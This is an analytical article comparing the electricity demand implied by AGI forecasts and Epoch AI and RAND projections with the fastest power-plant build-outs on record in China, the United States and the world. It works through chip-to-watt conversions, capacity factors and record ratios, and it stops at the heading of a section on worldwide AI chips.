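# Power demand in AGI scenarios compared with the fastest power build-outs on record

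## How a forecast about AI becomes a claim about electricity

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips in data centres, which use electricity both when a company trains a model and when people use it. A forecast that AI will reach a certain level of ability by a certain year therefore usually implies how many chips will be running by then and how much power they will need. That power is commonly measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The largest AI site that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had observed by June 2026 was the Colossus 2 data centre, at 946 megawatts (MW), or just under 1 GW. In several well-known forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, AI needs tens or hundreds of gigawatts by 2030. To assess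 whether that much power could be supplied so fast, we can compare these forecasts with the long record of how quickly countries have built power stations.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In it, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he committed himself to a chain of dated forecasts. The electricity figures are in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, where Aschenbrenner extrapolates the growth of the largest training clusters (the chips that work together to train one model) to 2030. He calls the tables containing these figures rough back-of-the-envelope calculations.

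AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story with dated events in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its figures for chips and power come from a supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean derives the world's stock of AI chips from the capacity of the chip industry and regards the result as an informed forecast, relatively independent of the scenario. His figures for how the leading company uses its chips, and for its power demand, depend far more on the rapid progress the story assumes.

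Epoch AI has published two kinds of projection. One is a feasibility study that estimates how large a training run the supply of power, chips and data would allow by 2030. The other, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), extrapolates trends and, according to Epoch AI's summary, does not model limits on power supply in detail. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, also extrapolates, and gives gigawatt totals for all AI data centres up to 2030. Those totals assume that chip supply keeps growing exponentially, according to RAND's announcement as repeated in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

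These differences affect what a comparison with past construction can test. A feasibility estimate already includes a judgement about how fast power supply can grow, whereas an extrapolation of chip sales can imply a faster build-out than the power industry has ever achieved without its author having considered whether that is possible. In a narrative scenario, the power figures depend partly on the events the writer chose to describe.

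### From chips to watts

The simpler of the two conversions multiplies chips by the power each one needs:

power = number of chips × watts per chip

The watts have to cover everything the chip depends on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rating of 700 W. A server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to EPRI, or 1,275 W per chip. In a large cluster, networking and other equipment bring this to about 1,500 W, which fits the 150 MW that the company xAI needed for 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Cooling and power distribution for the building add another 10–30%. Epoch AI's feasibility study uses 1,700 W for the whole package. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, so that cluster needed

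16,000 × 1,700 W = 27.2 million W, or about 27 MW.

Forecasts usually count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is any hardware with the processing performance of one H100. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power needed per H100e falls over time, but authors disagree about how fast. Dean assumes it falls from 1.3 kW in 2023 to 550 W in 2027, while Situational Awareness uses a constant 1 kW. A hundred million H100e would therefore need 55 GW at Dean's 2027 figure and 100 GW at the Situational Awareness figure.

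The other conversion starts from the computation. Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and if the developer wants to finish within a certain time, the power follows:

power = total training operations ÷ (operations per joule actually achieved × training time in seconds)

A joule is one watt for one second. "Actually achieved" is there because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data; EPRI puts the share of theoretical performance that large runs reach at 30–40%. Llama 3.1 405B again serves as the example. It took 4 × 10²⁵ operations over 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Meta used. At 40% utilisation that is 4 × 10¹⁴, and dividing by 1,700 W gives 2.35 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Then

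4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2.35 × 10¹¹ × 6.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 27 million W,

the same 27 MW as before. The match owes something to the choice of 40%, since at 30% the answer would be 36 MW. This formula is the useful one for a future training run, where nobody yet knows the number of chips.

The same method works for growth rates. EPRI divides the growth in training compute, about 4× a year, by the growth in training length (1.26×) and efficiency (1.4×), and finds that power demand grows 2.27× a year. This calculation treats the three rates as independent, which EPRI acknowledges they may not be. If power is a developer's limiting constraint, a more efficient chip may lead to a bigger training run on the same electricity instead of saving any. Aschenbrenner expects developers to use efficiency gains this way.

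### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and average output

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which energy is used, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of energy. One gigawatt sustained for the 8,760 hours in a year delivers 8.76 TWh, so dividing a yearly figure in TWh by 8.76 gives the average power in GW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Seattle, which uses about 9 TWh a year, or about 1 GW on average. The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that the world's data centres will consume 565 TWh in 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025, an increase in average power from 51 GW to 64.5 GW. According to Tom's Hardware, Gartner forecasts that servers built for AI will use 175 TWh in 2026, up from 95 TWh in 2025, or from 11 GW to 20 GW on average.

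A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce at one moment. Its capacity factor is its average output divided by that maximum, and for solar power it is low because of night, winter and cloud. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts output from large US solar plants in 2025 at 290 TWh, or an average of 33 GW. It also expects almost 70 GW of new solar to raise operating capacity by 49%, which implies about 143 GW at the end of 2025 and a capacity factor of roughly 23%. PV Tech's *Solar PV and wind account for record 17% of US electricity generation* cites 152.5 GW a month later, which would make the capacity factor 22%. Both results are probably a little low because panels installed during 2025 produced for only part of the year.

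Gas plants can run at nearly any hour, so about 11 GW of them could supply a constant AI load of 10 GW if each is available 90% of the time. Producing the same energy over a year would take about 43 GW of solar panels with a 23% capacity factor. If the panels cover the load for ten hours a day, batteries have to supply the other fourteen, which takes 140 GWh of storage, or 35 GW of batteries that can discharge at full power for four hours. This estimate leaves out storage losses, weeks with little sun, and the difference between summer and winter.

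*The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares data centres to refineries that run day and night as close to full capacity as possible, but measured use is lower. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, has said that its data-centre customers draw 60% of their rated capacity on average, and the experts Epoch AI consulted put the figure at 40–50%.

AI hardware runs at about 70% of its rated power, according to an estimate that EPRI cites. Treating an AI fleet as a constant load at its full rating therefore overstates the electricity a forecast implies by a factor of up to about 1.4.

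Most of these forecasts use the US power system as their yardstick. According to the EIA, its large plants generated 4,429 TWh in 2025, an average of 506 GW, and small-scale solar added about 11 GW. Nameplate capacity is far higher, at 1,400 GW plus 48 GW of storage, according to the American Public Power Association's *Americas Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026). The forecasts use slightly older and smaller values, such as the 1,200 GW of capacity and 477 GW of average output in 2023 in Epoch AI's feasibility study. On the newest figures, the system runs at about 36% of nameplate capacity. Much of the rest does not help supply a constant load, because solar and wind plants cannot produce on demand and some gas plants exist mainly for the few hours of highest consumption.

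AI's share of US electricity looks almost three times as large when measured against average output instead of capacity. A constant demand of 10 GW is 2% of US average output but 0.7% of capacity. Dean compares AI with capacity, while Aschenbrenner compares it with yearly generation. Epoch AI's guide to data centres lists US "total power capacity" as about 500 GW, but that figure is the country's average output.

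### One training run, one company, all the chips

A forecast of "10 GW for AI" can refer to a single training cluster, everything one company runs, or all the AI chips in a country or the world. A company needs far more chips than its largest training run uses, because it also serves customers, generates training data and tests ideas. Several companies do this at once. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading company draws 10 GW, the United States 50 GW and the world 60 GW. With a fifth of the company's chips on training runs, those runs would draw about 2 GW.

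Epoch AI estimates how much of the power capacity of US AI data centres a single training run could use. The best-supplied company might hold 33% of that capacity and might initially devote 80% of its share to one run, so the run could use about 26% of the national total. At that ratio, a 10 GW run implies a US fleet of nearly 40 GW. The distinction between run and fleet is especially important for Situational Awareness, because its 100 GW figure for 2030 is the power of one cluster and excludes the rest of the industry.

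A data centre site does not always correspond to one developer or one training run. Epoch AI's data list three users for Colossus 2 (Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI), while Google has trained single models across several data centres. Demand also continues after a training run ends a few months later, because the chips cost too much to leave idle and their owners move them to other work. A local utility may struggle most with the size of the largest site, but a national power system has to supply all the data centres at the same time.

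### Yearly additions and the record ratio

Most forecasts give the total gigawatts in place by some date, while construction records give the gigawatts added during a year. RAND's newsletter gives one figure of each kind, 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 and 68 GW in total by 2027. The 10 GW would be added to the 10.7 GW that RAND estimated for the start of 2025, bringing the total to about 21 GW at the end of that year. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the same total. Growing from there to 68 GW means adding 47 GW in two years, or about 24 GW a year.

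Figures for new generating capacity need the same care, because capacity can grow by far more than generation. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that the US added 53 GW in 2025 and that developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026. Yet the agency's short-term outlook forecasts that US generation will grow by only 1.1% in 2026, equivalent to 5 to 6 GW of average output. Batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it, make up 28% of the planned capacity. Solar, whose average output is well below its rated capacity, makes up 51%. Some of the new plants' output also replaces generation from older ones. Generation rises only as demand does, so the small increase does not measure how much electricity the new plants could deliver.

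The comparison between a forecast and the past then comes down to one number:

record ratio = yearly addition the forecast requires ÷ largest yearly addition on record

A forecast exceeds precedent if the ratio of the new demand it implies to the supply added in the build-out used for comparison is above 1. Both figures must use the same unit and cover the same territory and length of time. For example, if a forecast implies 20 GW of new constant load in a year, the ratio to the solar in American plans for 2026 is about 2, because those 44 GW of panels would deliver only about 10 GW on average. Dividing by 44 GW instead would give 0.45 and make the demand look easy to meet.

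Several forecasts cover chips worldwide, so dividing their totals by an American record inflates the ratio. The time period also matters, because exponential growth puts most of the construction at the end. A fleet that doubles every year from 10 GW to 80 GW adds an average of 23 GW a year over the three years, but 40 GW in the last year. The right comparison for the 40 GW is the best single year on record, and for the 23 GW average it is the best three-year stretch.

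Even a ratio below 1 does not guarantee enough power for AI, because the new plants built in the record years also supplied homes, factories and railways. If an AI fleet needed 0.8 of a record addition, only a fifth of the new power would be left for everyone else.

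## The fastest additions of electricity supply on record

China holds the record for building power plants by a wide margin. In 2025 it added 543 GW of generating capacity, about ten times as much as the United States added that year and equal to almost 40% of total US capacity. Most of it was solar and wind, which run well below their rated output, and China's average generation rose by only 56 GW. A forecast of AI power demand can therefore look modest compared with the capacity China added but very large compared with the increase in its generation.

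### What China's new plants can deliver

China had 3,891 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, up from 3,349 GW a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) and its communiqué for the year before. The increase of 543 GW is net of retirements, because the later total excludes plants that closed during 2025. It includes no batteries, because solar, wind, thermal, hydro and nuclear plants account for all of it. Thermal plants in China burn mostly coal, with some gas and biomass.

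The same two documents give the output of each source, which makes it possible to estimate what the new plants can supply. China's solar panels produced 1,173 TWh in 2025, an average of 134 GW. Their capacity averaged 1,044 GW over the year, taking the midpoint between its level at the start and at the end. Then

capacity factor of solar = 134 ÷ 1,044 ≈ 12.8%

expected average output of the new solar = 315 GW × 12.8% ≈ 40 GW.

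The table below repeats this for the other sources. Its last column gives the change in each source's actual output from 2024 to 2025. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Source | Capacity added in 2025 (GW) | Capacity factor in 2025 | Expected average output of the new plants (GW) | Actual change in output, 2024 to 2025 (average GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13% | 40 | +38 |
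| Wind | 119 | 22% | 26 | +15 |
| Thermal | 95 | 48% | 46 | −5 |
| Hydro | 12 | 38% | 5 | +4 |
| Nuclear | 2 | 90% | 1 | +4 |
| Total | 543 | | 119 | +56 |

The 543 GW of nameplate capacity should therefore produce about 119 GW on average, or 22% of that capacity. Solar makes up more than half of the capacity but only a third of the expected output. The pattern is similar across China's whole power system, where wind and solar plants made up 47.3% of capacity in 2025 but generated 22% of the electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

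The estimate depends somewhat on the capacity factors. In China Energy Portal's figures for 2021, which cover plants of 6 MW and above, solar ran for the equivalent of 1,281 hours at full power, wind for 2,232 and thermal for 4,448. Using those hours would raise the total from 119 GW to about 131 GW. The solar figure is a capacity factor of about 15%, compared with 23% for large American plants, so a gigawatt of panels supplies much less electricity in China.

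A larger uncertainty is how much the new thermal plants would run. China's thermal plants ran at 48% of capacity in 2025 because the grid did not need more from them, and their total output fell even as China added 95 GW of capacity. If the new plants ran at 90%, as a plant serving a constant load might, they would supply 85 GW instead of 46 GW, and the whole year's additions would supply about 158 GW. The fairest 2025 figure to compare with AI is therefore a range of 119 to 158 GW. The low end assumes that thermal plants run as much as they did in China in 2025, and the high end assumes that there is enough fuel and demand to run them almost continuously.

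### The years on either side of the record

The previous record was set in 2024, when China added 429 GW of capacity net of retirements, according to REGlobal. Solar made up 277 GW of this and wind 80 GW, according to Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*. Thermal capacity grew by 3.8%, or about 53 GW. At the capacity factors in the table, the 2024 additions would supply 87 GW on average, or 109 GW if the thermal plants ran at 90%.

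China has added generating capacity more slowly in 2026. Its total capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to National Energy Administration data reported in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is about 269 GW more than at the end of 2025. Solar contributed 124 GW, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), and wind contributed about 70 GW. That leaves roughly 75 GW for thermal, hydro and nuclear together.

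The slowdown comes almost entirely from solar. The growth rates in the October data imply that China added about 257 GW of solar in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice as much as in the same months of 2026. Wind additions were nearly the same in both periods.

Chinese developers finish many projects at the end of the year, so ten months of data can't be scaled up proportionally to twelve. In December 2024 alone, they added 113.6 GW. If China adds about 140 GW in the last two months of 2026, as it did in 2025, its total for the year will be around 410 GW. Matching the 2025 total of 543 GW would require 274 GW in November and December, so the 2025 record will probably stand for at least another year.

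Meanwhile, China's existing plants are running less. They averaged 2,406 hours of full output from January to October 2026, a capacity factor of 33%, which was 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) quotes Lauri Myllyvirta, lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, who predicted in January that the new coal and gas plants would probably cause utilisation to plummet. Building a lot of solar also lowers the average for all plants, so the October figure doesn't show how much less the coal plants ran. The drop does mean that capacity has been growing faster than demand for electricity. Generation by larger producers rose by only 1.8% in those ten months.

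### The largest rises in generation

Generation is a stricter test than capacity because it includes only electricity that somebody used. China's largest one-year rise in generation was very probably in 2021, when the National Bureau of Statistics of China recorded 8,534 TWh, up 9.7%, or about 755 TWh (86 GW on average). Generation rose by 633 TWh (72 GW) in 2024 and by 488 TWh (56 GW) in 2025. Capacity additions in 2021 were fairly ordinary, at about 174 GW, less than a third of the 2025 figure.

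The pandemic partly explains the 2021 increase. China's electricity consumption grew slowly in 2020 and then jumped by 10.3% in 2021, but the State Council puts average growth over the two years at 7.1%, or about 530 TWh a year (61 GW). Coal explains the other part. Thermal plants provided 63% of the extra electricity in 2021, largely by running more, as their average full-load hours rose from 4,211 to 4,448. A country with idle plants can raise generation quickly without building anything, so the 2021 record for added supply is a poor measure of how fast new plants can be built.

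The 72 GW added in 2024 is a better guide to underlying growth because it did not follow a slump. Generation had risen by an average of 460 TWh a year over the previous two years.

Some sources give smaller figures. Enerdata puts Chinese generation in 2024 at 9,418 TWh, up 4.6%, while the statistics bureau puts it at 10,087 TWh, up 6.7%. The lower number appears to come from a monthly series that covers only larger producers and shows solar output growing by 28% instead of 44%. The bureau's annual communiqués are the better source for a build record because they also include small installations.

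### The American record is from 2002

The United States added more capacity in 2002 than in any other year, at the height of a boom in gas-fired power plants. The figure usually given is about 58 GW, nearly all of it gas. This is consistent with EIA data, which show that the 53 GW added in 2025 was the most since 2002.

Unlike the Chinese figures, EIA's additions are gross, meaning they count new plants without subtracting those that close, and they include batteries. Developers added 15 GW of batteries in 2025, which leaves 38 GW of power plants: 27 GW of solar, less than 6 GW of wind, and the rest gas and other sources. They plan to add 24 GW of batteries in 2026 and 62 GW of power plants, made up of 43.4 GW of solar, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas.

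We can convert these capacities to average output as in the Chinese example, using capacity factors of 23% for solar, about a third for wind, and 48% to 90% for gas and other plants. The 2025 additions then supply an average of 11–13 GW, and those planned for 2026 would supply 17–20 GW. The gas plants built in 2002 supply 28–52 GW. The United States therefore added about the same nameplate capacity in 2002 as in 2025, but the 2002 additions could support up to four times as much constant load.

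The 2026 figure is less certain than the other two because developers reported their plans before the year began, and large projects are often late. It includes two delayed offshore wind farms, Vineyard Wind 1 and Revolution Wind, totaling 1.5 GW. Even if every project is finished on time, 2026 would add less power available day and night than 2002 did, though it would set an American record for nameplate capacity.

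### Estimating the world record

Solar has the clearest worldwide figures. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Record-Breaking Annual Growth in Renewable Power Capacity* reports that solar capacity grew by 451.9 GW in 2024. China added the most, 278 GW, followed by India with 24.5 GW. At China's capacity factor, the world's new solar would supply about 58 GW on average, and somewhat more if panels elsewhere get more sun.

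An estimate of the world's capacity additions from all sources in 2025 can start from China's 543 GW. According to IRENA (2025), the G20 group of large economies added 528.5 GW of renewable capacity in 2024. Chinese solar, wind and hydro made up about 370 GW of that, so the other members added around 155 GW. If they added the same amount in 2025, the world total was about 700 GW, with an average output of 150–190 GW, assuming that plants outside China average 20% of their capacity. This estimate leaves out new coal, gas and nuclear plants outside China and all additions outside the G20, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

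Factories already make enough solar cells for a faster build-out. Chinese manufacturers produced 833 GW of them in 2025, more than two and a half times what China installed at home. But a build-out requires more than panels. China spent $84.7 billion on its transmission grid in 2024, according to REGlobal, partly to connect that year's new plants.

World generation must have risen by more than China's 86 GW in 2021, because other economies were recovering too. China produces about a third of the world's electricity, and a world rise of roughly twice that amount is plausible, but it would again be a rebound. For underlying growth, China's rise of 72 GW in 2024 is a safe minimum for the world record. A world forecast that needs less new power than this in a year is within precedent.

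### Single power stations and single customers

National totals add up many projects in different places, and no single site comes near them. The largest power station in the world, the Three Gorges Dam in China, has a capacity of 22.5 GW. Construction began in 1994, the first turbines started in 2003 and the last of the main ones in 2012. The site added an average of 1.25 GW a year over the full eighteen years, or 2.5 GW a year over the nine years in which turbines were starting up. Its average output is about half its capacity because water levels vary.

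American stations are smaller. The largest, the Grand Coulee hydroelectric plant in Washington State, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and at least 27 plants exceed 2.5 GW, according to Epoch AI. Few of these are recent. The latest stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, or about 0.6 GW a year for a 3 GW plant. The SunZia wind project in New Mexico, which EIA expects to start commercial operation in 2026, will have 3.65 GW of capacity. At a capacity factor of one third, it would supply about 1.2 GW on average.

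A very large AI site also draws an unusual amount of power for a single customer. Aluminium smelters are among the most energy-intensive industrial facilities, and Epoch AI puts their maximum demand at about 1 GW. Colossus 2 is already close to that, at 946 MW. Northern Virginia has 5 GW of data-centre capacity, but it is spread across nearly 300 data centres. One region's grid can therefore connect several gigawatts of computing, but supplying the same power at one point is harder.

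An announced 5 GW campus would draw about five times as much power as a large smelter, but that comparison doesn't show whether the campus could get the power by a certain date. That depends on how fast the company can build plants beside the campus or connect it to existing ones. Using an existing station's spare output can shorten the wait, but it doesn't add to the national supply.

### Matching the record to the claim

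The single-site figures are the right comparison for a forecast about one training cluster at one location. A national record is the right comparison for a national AI fleet or for a cluster whose linked sites are spread over several regions, and the world record for all the AI chips in the world.

The comparison depends on the kind of supply as much as on the territory. Average output is a fairer measure than nameplate capacity, but using it assumes that batteries or other plants can supply power when solar panels can't. The strictest comparison counts only plants that can run at any hour. China added 96 GW of thermal and nuclear capacity in 2025, with an average output between 47 and 87 GW, and the United States added nearly 58 GW of gas plants in 2002.

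The choice of year can change the conclusion. If an American AI fleet grows by 26 GW of constant load in a year, the record ratio is 0.5 against the upper figure for 2002 (52 GW) and 2 against the upper figure for 2025 (13 GW). The forecast would be within historical precedent but would still require twice what American developers managed in 2025.

China's pace also looks less extreme relative to the size of its system. Its power plants generated an average of 1,151 GW in 2024, more than twice the 506 GW that American plants averaged in 2025. In 2025, China added 16% to the capacity it had at the start of the year. If the United States added the same percentage to its 1,400 GW, it would build 227 GW of new plants in a year, six times the 38 GW that American developers completed in 2025.

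The average output of China's 2025 additions was equal to 10–14% of the previous year's generation. At the same relative pace, the United States would add 52–69 GW a year. The lower end is about the same as the upper figure for the gas boom of 2002, so two quite different episodes suggest that roughly 50 GW of average output per year is the most for which a grid of American size has a precedent. However, the Chinese figure includes a lot of solar and wind and counts thermal plants at their actual rate of use, while the American figure holds only if gas plants run almost continuously.

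If only thermal and nuclear plants count, China's pace in 2025 is equivalent to 21–38 GW a year when scaled to the United States, less than the 28–52 GW that American developers added in 2002. The American grid was also smaller in 2002, so the difference is even greater relative to grid size. The 2002 boom is therefore the best precedent for a rapid American build-out of power that is available around the clock.

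The ranges for new capacity in the table assume that thermal plants run at between 48% and 90% of capacity. The second-to-last column gives each national record as a share of that country's average output, and the last column applies that share to today's American output. For the American rows, the share is of the 2025 system's output, which understates how large the 2002 boom was relative to the system at the time. Where a row gives a rise in generation, the nameplate column shows the capacity added in the same year.

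| Record | Nameplate GW per year | Average GW per year | Share of national output | Same pace in today's US system (average GW per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, all new capacity, 2025 (net) | 543 | 119–158 | 10–14% | 52–69 |
| China, new thermal and nuclear capacity, 2025 (net) | 96 | 47–87 | 4–8% | 21–38 |
| China, rise in generation, 2021 (rebound) | 174 | 86 | 9.7% | 49 |
| China, rise in generation, 2024 (underlying growth) | 429 | 72 | 6.7% | 34 |
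| United States, gas boom, 2002 (gross) | about 58 | 28–52 | 6–10% | 28–52 |
| United States, 2025 (gross, without batteries) | 38 | 11–13 | 2–3% | 11–13 |
| United States, plans for 2026 (gross, without batteries) | 62 | 17–20 | 3–4% | 17–20 |
| World, all new capacity, 2025 (estimate) | about 700 | about 150–190 | – | – |
| World, rise in generation, 2021 (rebound) | – | above 86, perhaps twice that | – | – |
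| Largest power station, Three Gorges, 1994–2012 | 1.25 | about 0.6 | – | – |
| Recent US station of 3 GW, built in five years | 0.6 | up to 0.5 | – | – |
| Large aluminium smelter (total demand, not a yearly addition) | – | about 1 | – | – |

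## Projections to 2030 by Epoch AI and RAND

Epoch AI finds it plausible that the world's AI chips will need more than 100 GW of power capacity by 2030, while RAND projects 327 GW. About 10 GW was in place at the start of 2025. Meeting Epoch AI's totals would require a build-out well within the record pace for both the world and the United States. Meeting RAND's total would also be within the world record, but if half of the new chips went to American data centres, the United States would probably have to add electricity faster than it ever has.

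### The 2024 estimate: a 6 GW training run

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Its baseline is Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 training chips needed 27 MW. If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

Power would grow much less than that. AI chips had been doing about 1.28 times as much work per watt each year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 4 by 2030. Meta trained Llama with numbers stored in 16 bits, and switching to 8 bits would make the chips about twice as efficient. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year. By 2030 they would last three times as long, so the same computation would need a third of the power. Together these changes give

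5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

208 × 27.2 MW ≈ 5.7 GW,

which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW. The result depends heavily on duration. Llama's run took 72 days, so the 2030 run would take about 216. If developers insisted on finishing in 72 days again, they would need 17 GW.

Epoch AI then estimated that a developer could get 1–5 GW for a single campus by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus of up to 5 GW. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, thought that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult. With 5 GW, the projected run would take more than 300 days.

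A developer that links several sites could use more. Epoch AI's central estimate starts with the capacity of all US data centres, about 40 GW, and lets it grow by 15% a year, in line with the plans of utilities:

all US data centres in 2030: 40 GW × 1.15⁶ ≈ 90 GW

left for AI, if other uses grow 8% a year to 60 GW: 90 − 60 = 30 GW

available to one training run: 30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The percentages in the last line are the best-supplied company's share and the fraction of that share it might give to one run. On these numbers, a 6 GW run is feasible, but only narrowly.

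The 30 GW for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI considers growth of 10–30% a year achievable for all data centres. At 10%, 11 GW would be left for AI, of which the largest training run could use 3 GW. At 30%, that run could use 35 GW. Epoch AI's range for the largest run is 2–45 GW, which also allows for uncertainty about current capacity.

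Delays in building and connecting power infrastructure limit the supply in this estimate more than cost does. According to Epoch AI, powering the chips by 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves, even if AI developers had to pay for new power plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but transmission lines typically take about ten, and new plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts already expected, which makes the study cautious. The extra 50 GW for all data centres is about 8 GW a year, less than a third of even the low estimate for the American gas boom of 2002.

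### The 2025 revision: 4–16 GW

A year later, the largest runs were using 100–150 MW. xAI had trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100 chips. The 2024 estimate implied growth of about 2.4× a year, which would have put the largest run at only around 50 MW by early 2025.

The paper that Epoch AI wrote with EPRI in August 2025 starts from a baseline of about 100 MW and forecasts growth of 2.2–2.9× a year. It assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.2× a year, that hardware becomes 33–52% more efficient each year, and that runs become 10–20% longer. Dividing compute growth by the other two rates gives

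4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3 with fast efficiency gains and longer runs

4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9 with slower gains and shorter runs.

The paper also varies the growth rate of compute and samples many random combinations of the three rates. In the median result, the power needed for the largest training run grows 2.6× a year. Across the combinations, the largest run would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, with about 9 GW in 2030 at the median rate.

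The upper end is so high mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer as quickly as they had been. Their length had been growing by 26% a year across notable models and by about 50% a year among the largest ones. At 26%, a 100-day run would grow to 400 days in six years. Earlier research cited in the paper found that no run should last longer than 14–15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. Companies that release new models every few months have reason to keep their runs much shorter than that.

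If the amount of computation keeps growing while its duration levels off, developers need more chips running at once. Slowing the growth in duration from 26% to 10% a year, with everything else unchanged, nearly doubles the power needed by 2030. But developers could instead accept slower growth in computation. For this reason, EPRI's paper also includes a simpler projection, which continues the 2.2× annual growth in power since 2018 and ends near the bottom of the range.

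Neither projection accounts in detail for how much electricity companies can obtain, and Epoch AI's summary says that growth at the upper end may not be feasible. The paper describes runs of 10 GW by 2030 as uncertain, even across several sites. The 16 GW figure is therefore a projection of the power developers would need if computation kept growing, and no one has shown that they could obtain that much.

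Other estimates are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems and measures the trend among 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Their power demand doubled about every 13 months. If that trend continues from the 300 MW of xAI's Colossus in March 2025, the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030, with two million chips costing $200 billion. Pilz and colleagues think the chips and the money can probably be found, and expect power to be the main constraint. According to TweakTown, RAND estimates that a single training run would need 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030.

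This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these figures extend much the same trend in training. No newer forecast has replaced them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 4–16 GW for the largest training runs in 2030.

### One run and one power station

A 4 GW training run would use more power than most of the largest American power stations can produce. A 16 GW run would need more than twice the capacity of Grand Coulee, the largest of them at 6.8 GW, and more than the Three Gorges Dam's average output of about 11 GW.

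Building that much supply at one site by 2030 would mean adding 0.8–3.2 GW a year for five years. A recent American station of 3 GW added at most 0.5 GW of average output per year of construction, which gives a record ratio between 1.6 and 6. Three Gorges, the world's largest power station, added about 1.25 GW of average output a year while its turbines were starting up, which gives a ratio of 0.6–2.6. Only Three Gorges offers a precedent for supplying a run of up to about 6 GW. The middle forecast of about 9 GW would require about 1.4 times that pace.

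A campus can, however, draw on several power stations. Meta intends to expand its Louisiana site to at least 2 GW and plans to supply it from three new gas plants. A campus can also use existing plants through the grid, but Epoch AI thinks a single campus is unlikely to get more than 10 GW from one local network. It expects the data centres of Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster, to reach about 10 GW combined by 2030.

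Developers can avoid local power limits by training one model at several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then exchange the resulting adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. Long distances between sites and limited cable capacity could slow this process.

The distance between data centres would do little to limit a training run split among them. Epoch AI considered data centres across the United States connected by an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, where travel time would add 110 milliseconds to each exchange of data. That would still allow 240 million exchanges in 300 days, enough for a run 300 times larger than the one projected for 2030.

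Cable capacity is a tighter limit. With one of the best network switches available in 2024, exchanging the adjustments for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds. That would cap the run at 3 × 10²⁸ operations, about a seventh of the projected size. Using many switches in parallel, and the faster ones expected by 2030, would raise the cap to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹, enough for the projected run. Epoch AI considers the cost of the extra fibre modest for a project of this size.

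Google has already spread a training run for its Gemini models over data centres in several metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. According to EPRI, Anthropic has predicted that the largest runs will need linked clusters of 5 GW by 2027, but it gave no concrete plan for building one. That is well above the paper's own forecast of 1–2 GW by 2028.

If a developer spreads a 16 GW training run over eight sites, each needs 2 GW, which is within the range of an ordinary large power station. The relevant comparison is then with the national record. The run would require adding about 3 GW a year over five years, around a tenth of what the gas boom added in 2002. The distance between the sites still affects which shortages the developer avoids. Two data centres 30 miles apart may have separate grid connections but depend on the same utility and regional power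 plants.

Linking sites does not reduce total power demand. If one training run can use 26% of US AI capacity, as Epoch AI assumes, a 16 GW run implies about 60 GW of AI capacity nationwide.

### All AI chips: 100 GW worldwide

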